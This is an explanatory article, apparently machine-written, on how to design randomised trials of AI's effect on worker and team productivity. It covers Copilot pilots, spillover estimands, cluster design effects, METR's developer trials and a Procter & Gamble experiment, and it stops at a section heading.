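# How to design trials that measure what AI does to team performance

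## What an AI uplift trial estimates

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without access to an AI system and compares what they achieve. Uplift is the change in human performance that the access causes, measured against a stated alternative, and it can be negative. Researchers have run such trials on customer service, programming and legal work. They have also used tasks that stand in for making biological weapons, because AI companies and governments want to know how much a model would help someone trying to make one. The method comes from medicine, where randomised controlled trials have long been the standard way to test treatments.

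But employers mostly buy AI for people who work together. Teammates share drafts, advice and mistakes, so it is less clear what "the effect of AI" on their work means.

### Surveys, before-and-after comparisons and volunteers

The easiest way to evaluate an AI assistant is to hand out licences and ask people how it went. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is a fairly careful example. The British ministry gave 1,000 staff, about 70% of them volunteers, Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams for three months in late 2024. It asked them to keep a diary for one week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and guessing how long it would have taken without; 32% responded. The evaluation found small time savings on most kinds of task and no evidence that these led to higher productivity. The times without Copilot were guesses,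 and the ministry described its own method as "evidence-without-a-counterfactual".

A larger pilot in the same months had the same weakness. The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 employees. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports a headline result of 26 minutes saved per day, but Microsoft acknowledged that the results "reflect self-reported experiences".

Allocating licences at random is not enough if a trial still relies on participants' own estimates of the time they saved. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random but still relied on such estimates. After adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered, HMRC estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, less than half the weekly total implied by the other pilot's 26 minutes a day. The two pilots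 covered different staff, so the adjustment may not explain the whole gap. HMRC also lacked an outcome that it could measure in the same way for people with and without the tool.

Comparing records of a team's output before and after it gets AI is better than guessing the AI's effect, but output can also change because people improve with practice or clients come and go. Extreme results also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called regression to the mean. The Dutch trial protocol *Hotspotters Project* addresses this problem in medicine, where patients selected for very heavy use of care tend to use less of it later, whatever anyone does for them. Similarly, if a firm gives AI to its slowest team after a terrible quarter, the team's output will probably recover even if the AI has no effect.

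A trial can compare AI users with non-users over the same period. The UK Department for Work and Pensions did this for Copilot and estimated that job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher among users on a seven-point scale. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* lists the limitations, including that licences were not assigned at random and that there was no data from before the trial.

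Comparing people who choose to use a tool with those who don't can be badly misleading, as a trial of a workplace wellness programme at the University of Illinois shows. The trial covered 4,834 employees and chose at random who was offered the programme. The health-policy blog The Incidental Economist reported that 7.2% of employees who took part left their jobs, against 15.4% of those who did not. Between the two random groups the gap was much smaller, with 10.8% leaving among those offered the programme and 12% among the rest. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* notes that the employees who joined had already spent less on medical care the year before and went to the gym more often. NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness* reports no significant effect on productivity after more than two years. With an AI assistant, the people who choose to use it are likely to be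 those who already enjoy new tools and are good at them.

### What random assignment recovers

A hypothetical firm has 24 teams of eight people who write reports for clients. Amira and Ben are two of its 192 employees. Each has two potential outcomes for next month: the number of reports they would finish with the AI, Y(1), and the number they would finish without it, Y(0).

| | With AI, Y(1) | Without AI, Y(0) | Effect |
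|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | +1 |

The average effect is 2 reports. Each person spends the month either with the AI or without it, so we can observe only half of the table (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). Suppose Amira, the stronger worker, volunteers to use the AI and Ben works without it. The firm compares her 12 reports with his 6 and concludes that the effect is 6 reports. But the AI added only 3 reports to Amira's total (12 − 9), and the other 3 are how many more she would have written than Ben without it (9 − 6).

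Suppose a coin flip decides who gets the AI. On heads, Amira gets it and the difference is 12 − 6 = 6. On tails, Ben gets it and the difference is 7 − 9 = −2. Neither result equals the true average effect of 2, but the average of the two does. Randomisation ensures only that the estimate is right on average over the possible coin flips. A single trial needs a large sample to get reliably close to the true effect.

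The table also rests on the assumption that Amira's output may depend on her own access to AI but not on Ben's, because it has only one column for work with AI and one for work without. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives vaccines as the standard counterexample, since my risk of infection depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated. In an office, if Ben asks Amira a question and she answers with the AI's help, her access changes Ben's "without AI" figure.

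### Three effects in one team

With interference, two columns are too few. Amira could in principle have a different output under each of the 256 ways of distributing AI access among eight people. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial across villages in Honduras, made two simplifying assumptions that carry over well. The first is that people affect one another within a group but not across groups. The second is that the number of other people in the group who have the treatment matters, but not who they are. Amira then has sixteen potential outcomes. We can write each as Y(a, s), where a is 1 if she has the AI and 0 if she does not, and s is the number of her seven colleagues who have it.

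An estimand is the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate, and this notation gives three for a team.

- The effect of giving one member AI, while everyone else's access stays as it is: Y(1, s) − Y(0, s). This is the direct effect, and it may vary with s. Being the only person in the team with AI could be worth more than being the eighth, or less.
- The effect on colleagues who lack it: Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0). This is spillover, also called the indirect effect.
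- The effect of giving it to everyone: Y(1, 7) − Y(0, 0), the total effect.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) credits this family of effects to Hudgens and Halloran, writing in 2008, and *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) adds the identity that ties them together. The total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect:

Y(1, 7) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 7) − Y(0, 7)] + [Y(0, 7) − Y(0, 0)]

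An employer deciding whether to buy AI licences for the whole firm needs to know the total effect of giving everyone AI. A trial that gives AI to half of each team and compares teammates with each other estimates only a direct effect, the effect of a person's own access on their own work. If one person's AI-assisted work also saves colleagues time, the comparison misses that gain and understates the total effect. If it gives them extra checking to do, the comparison overstates the total effect.

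*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment with Copilot, had this limitation. It assigned licences person by person, and even in what it called "high saturation" teams, only 37% of coworkers had access on average. The paper acknowledges that the experiment may have been unable to detect team-level effects. A trial can separate the effects by assigning each group a share of members to treat, then picking those members at random. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops statistical tests for this design. Whether the design is worth the extra effort depends on the question, because interference is a nuisance in some settings and the main interest in others (*Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, 2015).

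### Compared with what

Each of these differences compares work with AI to work without it, and the trial's designers have to decide what "without AI" includes. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which the e-commerce company Alibaba tested an assistant on 5,940 new customer service agents. Agents in the control arm (an arm is one of the groups that a trial compares) kept their standard support software, so the trial estimated what the assistant added to that software. This may be much less than the assistant would add to a telephone and a manual alone.

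The uplift a trial estimates depends on what the AI is compared with. Suppose a team closes 20 cases a week with no digital help, 26 with web search, 30 with last year's AI model and 33 with this year's. The uplift from this year's model is 13 cases a week over no digital help, 7 over web search and 3 over last year's model. All three figures are correct. A firm deciding whether to upgrade from last year's model needs the 3-case figure, while a regulator asking what the model adds for someone who has only a search engine needs the 7-case figure.

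A researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summed up the point about controls by saying "it's always relative to something". Another warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model is compared only with its predecessor, every step looks small while the gap between aided and unaided work keeps growing.

The outcome and the version of the AI matter just as much. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% while they had it, but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it, both relative to students with no AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss on the exam.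 A usable estimand therefore has to state whose performance is measured, on what, with which AI, compared with what and over what period. For the firm, it might be the average change in reports finished per employee over three months if every team member had a particular assistant in addition to the search engine and office software they use now.

### Access, use and teams as units

Some people given the AI will never open it, and some not given it will find their own. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the arms as assigned, whether or not people complied. It preserves the random comparison and measures the effect of giving out licences, which is the employer's practical question.

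Dropping the people who ignored the tool brings back the Illinois problem, since those who use it differ from those who don't. A valid alternative is to divide the average effect of access by the share of people who use the tool. If access raises output by 6% on average and 60% of people use it, the effect among users is 6 / 0.6 = 10%. This assumes that access does nothing for non-users and that nobody in the control arm uses the AI. The first assumption is shaky in a team, because non-users work with users. Still, the intention-to-treat effect can hide a real effect among people who engage more. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, found lower readmission rates among patients who took a greater part in a care programme, and argue that the standard analysis misses such effects. Their analysis has to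 account for who was likely to engage, because engagement was not randomised.

Suppose the firm wants to know the effect of giving AI to everyone, so it assigns whole teams, 12 to each arm. Each team is a cluster, a group that the trial randomises as one unit. Teammates share a manager, clients and habits, so their results resemble each other. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. It ranges from 0, where teammates are no more alike than people on different teams, to 1, where teammates' results are identical and measuring all eight adds no information beyond measuring one.

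For eight unrelated people, the variance of their average is σ²/8, where σ² is the variance of one person's outcome. Correlation between each pair raises it to (σ²/8)(1 + 7ρ). The general multiplier, for clusters of m people, is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1 for the firm, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so a trial of whole teams needs 1.7 times as many people as a trial of unrelated individuals for the same precision. The firm's 192 employees then provide about as much information as 113 independent ones. If ρ were 0.3, that number would fall to 62, so it would help to estimate ρ from the firm's past records before the trial starts. Having only 24 teams also causes problems that this formula does not cover.

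*Effectiveness of Workplace Interventions to Improve Health and Well-Being*, a review of trials among health and social service workers, found that many cluster trials did not account for clustering in their analysis. In the firm, that mistake would make the reported standard error too small. The true one would be 1.3 times as large (the square root of 1.7), so chance differences would be mistaken for effects too often.

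### Two accounts of the field's methods

Two papers from 2026 survey how researchers run these trials and how they should run them. Both sort the problems by type of validity, a scheme from social science. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the difference inside the trial. External validity is whether the result carries over to other people, tasks and tools. Construct validity is whether the trial's measures and conditions represent what they are supposed to. For example, the number of finished reports is a poor measure of whether the advice is good.

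Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. They describe nine challenges: realistic measurement, choice of controls, recruitment, uneven skill with AI, models that change mid-trial, spillover and contamination (direct use of AI by people assigned to work without it), participants' expectations, sparse documentation, and interpreting results after models have advanced. They consider only the changing models to be a problem specific to AI. The rest have precedents in older trials, though the usual remedies for controls, AI skill, spillover and contamination, and expectations are no longer enough. They match these challenges with nine solutions, including shared task libraries and fixed model versions.

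The interviews show which problems researchers report, but not how large the resulting errors are. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. The interviews also produced little about statistical precision, so the paper leaves out a fourth type of validity, statistical conclusion validity, which is a serious omission for trials of teams.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) keeps the fourth type, adds transparency as a fifth principle, and turns the five into 33 guidelines. They include choosing one primary outcome in advance, making intention-to-treat the main analysis and, for novel claims, replacing the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 with p < 0.005. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Combined with the firm's design effect, this brings the sample to nearly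 three times what a naive calculation would suggest. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. It avoids the word "uplift" on the ground that it presumes improvement.

### What to randomise

The guidelines recommend matching the unit of randomisation to the pattern of interference, but researchers differ over what that requires. Some randomise tasks, so that each worker does some with AI and some without. Others randomise people, as Alibaba did, or newly formed groups working on a fixed task. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), for example, put 450 students at a Chinese university into 150 new teams. A firm can also randomise whole existing teams, or give AI to every team eventually and randomise when each one gets it, which is called a stepped-wedge trial in medicine.

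Supporters of these designs disagree about four things. The first is whether contamination and spillover distort comparisons between colleagues badly enough to justify randomising teams. The second is how long a trial must run for people to learn the tool, when the tool itself may change in the meantime. The third is how much anyone can conclude from a dozen teams per arm, given that even *Too Late to Prune*, with 30 per condition, planned only to detect differences of about 0.74 standard deviations. The fourth is how much of a measured effect comes from being watched or from expecting the AI to help, since people nearly always know whether they have one.

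## Randomising tasks within each worker

The smallest thing a trial can randomise is a single task. Workers list tasks they plan to do, a coin flip decides whether they may use AI on each one, and researchers compare how long the two sets take. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials like this with software developers. The first, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers slower. Later that year the group tried again with newer tools, but so many developers disliked working without AI that METR (2026) called the results unreliable.

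### Why randomise tasks

Most earlier experiments on AI and programming either gave developers artificial tasks or measured real work by counting lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite an experiment with an artificial task, in which developers built a very basic web server and finished 56% faster with AI. They object that little real programming looks like this, and that the AI had probably seen plenty of similar code in training. Counting lines of code or pull requests is also unreliable, because AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done. Code can get wordier, and developers can split one change into three.

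METR's design avoids both problems. The developers bring real tasks from their own projects and write them down before randomisation, so the AI can't affect what counts as a task. The outcome is how long each task takes.

The design also needs fewer people, because differences between workers cancel out. If Amira is faster than Ben and each does half their tasks with AI, her speed affects the results with and without AI equally.

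The design effect shows how much this can help. Take 16 workers with 16 tasks each, treat each worker as a cluster of tasks, and suppose that 30% of the variation in task times lies between workers. Assigning whole workers to one arm or the other multiplies the required sample by 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5. Splitting each worker's tasks evenly between the arms multiplies it by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because only the variation within workers remains. The ratio is about 7.9, so these 16 people give as much precision as roughly 126 people who each work in only one arm. (This assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone, which is doubtful.)

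That efficiency matters because realistic trials tend to be very small. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these tools, mentions two studies that let developers bring their own work, one with 19 participants and the other, METR's, with 16.

### The early-2025 trial

Those 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 contributions, and the codebases averaged over a million lines. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly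 used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on fixes after another developer had reviewed the code.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this model:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The model uses logarithms because the tasks ran from minutes to hours, and AI is more likely to change a task's time by some percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. The percentage change is e^β − 1.

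The answer was that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Comparing the raw average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for the developers' forecasts reduces it to 19%. The estimate falls because the AI-allowed tasks were, by chance, slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the rest. The adjustment adds no bias, because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

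Two checks also support the result. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report, so misreported hours are unlikely to explain it. Developers also rarely used AI when the rules forbade it; the researchers found it in only 3 of 54 such recordings. In 16.4% of the AI-allowed recordings the developer didn't use AI at all, so the 19% slowdown is an intention-to-treat effect.

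The recordings help explain why AI slowed the developers down. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their large, old codebases also mattered, and they warn against extending the result to other settings or later models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe fast progress in the public models up to November 2026, so the 19% slowdown is now a historical figure about early-2025 tools.

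### The gap between felt and measured speed

The trial's other finding may hold for longer. METR asked the developers for estimates before and after the work, and asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
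| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken about 80. Guesses like those in the Copilot pilots can therefore be wrong even about whether AI saves time or adds it.

The developers were too optimistic across the board, but they ranked their tasks in roughly the right order. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). They also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where developers had predicted the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank.

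One possible explanation is that AI made the work easier without making it faster. Some developers reported less effort with AI, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If so, AI may have given them a benefit that completion times don't measure.

People's own estimates have since grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, though METR said there were reasons to doubt estimates that large. We can't correct such surveys by subtracting the 39-point gap found in the early-2025 trial, because that gap comes from 16 people using tools that hardly anyone would choose now, and they were estimating time rather than value.

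### The late-2025 trial

METR started again in August 2025, as developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task with little supervision. The new trial had 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers came from the original 16, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable signal.

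The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

The difference between the +19% and the −18% is not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved over half a year. The ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen, and they returned with more practice and for a third of the pay. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

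The main problem was selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. The earlier rate of $150 might have persuaded some of them. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, because being assigned to work without AI would be so painful.

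To see what this does, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% on six of them and 60% on the other four. The true saving is

(6 × 1 + 4 × 6) / 100 = 30 hours out of 100, or 30%.

Now suppose the developer holds back the four tasks best suited to AI and submits only the other six. The trial randomises these six properly, everyone follows the rules, and the estimate is 10%, which is correct for those six tasks. A larger sample of similarly chosen tasks would only narrow the confidence interval around 10%. The same arithmetic applies if the trial loses four out of ten developers instead of tasks.

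Tasks left unfinished after randomisation bias the estimate in a similar way. Some developers in the late-2025 trial were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose the four tasks with the big savings take 20 hours each without AI and 8 with it, while the other six take 10 hours without and 9 with. If each arm has ten tasks in this mix, the average is 14 hours without AI and 8.6 with it, a saving of 39%. If developers abandon the four long tasks in the no-AI arm, its average falls to 10 hours and the saving appears to be 14%. Adjusting for forecasts doesn't correct this bias, because no finished task in the no-AI arm resembles the missing ones.

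Dropout was a smaller worry in early 2025, when developers failed to finish seven no-AI tasks and six AI-allowed tasks. Those who finished all their tasks still showed a 21% slowdown.

### How large is the bias?

METR argues that its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. I find this convincing about the direction of the bias, but its size is much harder to estimate. The argument depends on developers holding back the tasks where AI helps most, and the early-2025 trial suggests that they can tell roughly which tasks those are.

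The blogger TFD (2026) analysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that their speed-ups would have been near the top of the observed range, which raised the overall estimate to 20%.

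TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large speed-ups. The one-hour cut-off was chosen after trying several, favouring those that produced a bigger gap, and the post doesn't quantify the uncertainty. The assumption that half the tasks are missing also goes beyond the evidence, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, which could be a small part of their work.

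On the other hand, the withheld tasks could be far more extreme than anything in the data. Suppose they would have made up a quarter of the new developers' working hours without AI, and the 4% saving applies to the rest. If AI saves 12% on the withheld tasks, the true average saving is 6%. If it saves 60%, the true average is 18%, and for tasks like the 2-hour-or-20-hour ones it would be higher still. We can't tell from the trial which is closer, because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

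### Counting hours when agents run in parallel

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks take. In early 2025, METR asked developers to count only active time, which is easy enough if you work on one thing at a time. By late 2025, some developers were starting an agent on one task and doing something unrelated while it ran, and they told METR that they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

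Suppose Amira has two tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With an agent, each needs one hour of her attention and one hour of the agent working alone. She switches between them every few minutes and finishes both in about two hours instead of four, a saving of 50%. If she records the time from start to finish, each task takes two hours and the AI appears to save no time. If she records only the time she actively works on each task, she gets one hour per task and the correct 50% saving, provided that she adds up dozens of short stretches correctly.

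But if she has nothing else to do and watches the agent for that hour, active time understates how much of her time the AI task took. If she works on a task from the no-AI arm while she waits, the interruptions will probably slow that task down, which makes the AI look better than it is.

A trial could avoid this problem by randomising whole days and counting what Amira finishes on each. She would work either with agents all day or without them all day, so parallel work would stay inside one condition. But the researchers would have to compare days with different tasks in them, and Amira could save her most tedious jobs for an AI day.

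### Do a worker's tasks affect one another?

Comparing tasks within a worker assumes no interference between tasks, rather than between people, and this assumption can fail in several ways. The developers in METR's trials knew their assignments and chose their own order. If they did the no-AI tasks in the morning and left the others for when they were tired, AI would look slower than it is. An AI-assisted task might also teach a developer something about the codebase that speeds up the next task without AI, which would shrink the measured difference.

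Becker and colleagues acknowledge the problem with ordering. No developer reported choosing the order in this way, but the researchers couldn't see the developers' whole working day and don't rule it out. A simple fix is to randomise the order too, or to reveal the condition for each task only when the developer is about to start it. Either change makes the work a little less natural, and neither stops knowledge from carrying over between tasks, though choosing tasks from unrelated parts of a project would reduce that.

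### Sixteen people

The 246 tasks came from only 16 developers, and AI may help some people and hinder others. Becker and colleagues estimate that 75% of these developers were slower with AI. Randomising the tasks supports a conclusion about these developers and their tasks. But to draw a conclusion about experienced developers in general, we have to treat the 16 as a sample of them, which makes the relevant sample size 16 rather than 246.

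The paper reports several versions of its confidence interval. Allowing for correlation among each developer's tasks changed the interval little, but repeatedly resampling developers at random, and then tasks within each developer, made it somewhat wider. The lower end of the main interval is a 2% slowdown, so the interval could not widen much before it included no effect.

The sample is too small to break down further. The first analysis showed a speed-up of about 25% for developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, but only one developer was in that group. A second developer later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and also belonged in it. Adding him reduced the estimated speed-up to roughly zero.

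In principle, the remedy is to recruit more developers, and the late-2025 trial had more than three times as many. But its sample was limited to developers who would still agree to work without AI.

### When AI changes the work itself

Even when the task list is fixed in advance, the quality of the work can differ between conditions. Some developers in the late-2025 trial told METR that theirs did, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, although this could easily be chance (p = 0.16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. Researchers can check for such differences by asking reviewers to grade the finished work without knowing which condition it came from.

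A harder problem is that people choose different tasks once they have AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) separates three quantities: uplift on the tasks people would have done anyway, uplift on the tasks they do once they have AI, and uplift in the value of their work. The first two can differ widely. Suppose that without AI, Amira spends an eight-hour day on three reports and one chart, which take two hours each. AI doesn't speed up the reports but cuts the time for a chart to 15 minutes. Her old day's work now takes 6.25 hours, an uplift of 8 / 6.25 = 1.28 times. But because charts are now so quick, she makes eight of them along with her three reports. Without AI, this new day's work would have taken 22 hours, an uplift of 22 / 8 = 2.75 times.

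The gain in value should lie between these two numbers. Amira could have repeated her old mix of work 1.28 times over but preferred the new mix, so the gain should be at least 1.28. It should also be well below 2.75, because she would never have spent two hours on the eighth chart. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR's summary of the argument, states that in general uplift on old tasks is no greater than uplift in value, which is no greater than uplift on new tasks.

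The uplift that a task-level trial measures depends on which tasks people list. The trial gives the low figure if they list what they would have done anyway, and moves towards the high one if they list work they would only consider doing with AI. The researchers could ask developers to mark which tasks they would still do without AI, and then report the two groups separately. That would make the result easier to interpret, but the trial still wouldn't measure value.

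### METR's alternatives

METR listed six directions for further work, none of which keeps all the advantages of the original design.

- Run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. This goes straight at the refusals, since a few days without AI are easier to bear than months. It leaves less time to observe ordinary work.
- Give everyone the same fixed task. Developers can't hold back tasks that they didn't choose, but the task is no longer their own. METR has since piloted a version that randomly assigned people to two AI models, with nobody working unaided (METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026)).
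- Randomise developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This reduces the selection of tasks, but METR expects it to make the selection of people worse and to have less statistical power.
- Use observational data, such as code repositories and transcripts of people working with AI.
- Use questionnaires, with better questions and records of how people spend their time. After the early-2025 results, these need some outside check.
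- Test what agents can do without a human. This avoids the recruitment problem, but it measures the AI's own ability, and uplift also depends on what people do with it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an observational study of how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers used internal performance data, staffing and computing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They estimated that models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. An assessment like this can cover a whole organisation, which a list of tasks cannot, but it has no randomly chosen comparison group.

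The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring uplift without a new control arm. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks takes a person without AI, then pay engineers to do them with each new model. The post estimates a cost of around $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI. Nobody would have to give up AI, but any error in the estimated times would directly affect the measured uplift. I think this could work for tracking progress from one model to the next, because the same error affects every comparison, but it is a weak basis for saying how large the uplift is.

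### Why the design cannot measure the effect on a team

Randomising tasks within each worker can't measure AI's total effect on a team, even if everyone complies and task times are recorded perfectly. Suppose all eight members of Amira's team join such a trial. Each of them has AI for about half of their tasks, so every task, in either condition, is done in a team that is half using AI. No team has AI for all of its tasks or for none of them, so the trial can't compare the two.

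Extra work for colleagues is also missing from the results. In METR's early-2025 trial, another developer typically reviewed each finished piece of code. The result included the time the original developer spent on corrections, but not the reviewer's time. If AI saves Amira 30 minutes on a task and Ben then needs 40 extra minutes to check it, the trial records a gain of 30 minutes even though the team has lost 10.

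This seems to happen in practice. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed coding activity, project records and calendars from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. But a trial that timed individual tasks would have recorded the faster coding and missed the queue for review. To capture the effect of that queue, researchers have to randomise units larger than a task and measure what the whole team finishes.

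## Randomising people or newly formed groups on a fixed task

Researchers can also choose one task, give it to everyone and randomise who can use AI. Participants work alone or in groups that the researchers form for the trial. Setting the task avoids the main problem in METR's second developer trial, which was developers holding back the tasks on which AI helps most. If each group hands in a single piece of work, the trial measures what the group achieved together.

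### Why give everyone the same task

A shared task makes quality much easier to compare, because graders can mark every answer on the same scale without knowing who had AI. When developers bring their own work, a grader has to weigh a bug fix in one project against a new feature in another.

Each person usually works in only one condition, so differences in ability no longer cancel out. This makes the results less precise, and the trial needs far more people to compensate. But they only have to take part for a few hours, and researchers can form a hundred new pairs faster than they can persuade one firm to enrol a dozen of its working teams.

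The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried a simple version with people working alone. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot in which 500 people recruited online did standard workplace tasks, either with a language model from early 2025 or without AI. AISI based its four tasks on a US government catalogue of job activities, picking those shared by as many professions as possible. Automated graders marked the answers, and people marked a sample as a check.

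Participants with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute. Points per minute is the score divided by the time, so the two gains together imply that people with AI took roughly 22% less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). AISI reports no statistically significant difference in time taken, but the pilot was too small to tell a difference of that size from chance.

The results also depended heavily on the task. When people had to interpret information for others, AI cut the time by 42% without a detectable gain in quality. When they had to organise and plan work, AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. AISI attributes this to AI being weaker at open-ended strategic work. The grading may also have contributed, because human and automated graders agreed least on the planning task, and noisy marks make a real effect harder to detect.

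### The Procter & Gamble experiment

A trial at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, gave a fixed kind of task to pairs as well as individuals. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first covered 776 professionals, and the version published in June 2026 covers 791.

The experiment ran between May and July 2024. Each participant spent a day in an online workshop, developing an idea, such as a new product or new packaging, for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions: 154 people worked alone without AI, 155 worked alone with it, 115 pairs worked without AI and 126 pairs worked with it. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, matched at random. The pairs worked over Microsoft Teams, and one member shared a screen and submitted the pair's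 proposal.

People in the AI conditions got a tool built on GPT-4, an hour of training and a document of recommended prompts. The researchers told participants that each person would get a personalised version of the workshop, but not that there were several conditions. Participants with the best proposals would get to present them to business leaders. The researchers picked winners separately within each condition, so nobody had to compete against people with better tools.

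Experts with backgrounds in business and technology scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from. Each proposal received more than three scores on average. The researchers converted the scores to standard deviations, with the average for people working alone without AI set to zero.

| Quality score | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.373 | +0.373 |
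| In a pair | 0.245 | 0.392 | +0.147 |
| Effect of a colleague | +0.245 | +0.019 | |

Nobody told the expert graders who had used AI, but they may have been able to guess. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 890 with it, and many participants with AI kept more than three quarters of its sentences in the final proposal. An expert who had read a few dozen proposals could probably spot the pattern, and may also have given longer ones higher marks for looking more thorough. Asking graders to guess which proposals were written with AI would show how well the blinding worked, and a word limit would remove the most obvious clue.

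### Separating the colleague from the AI

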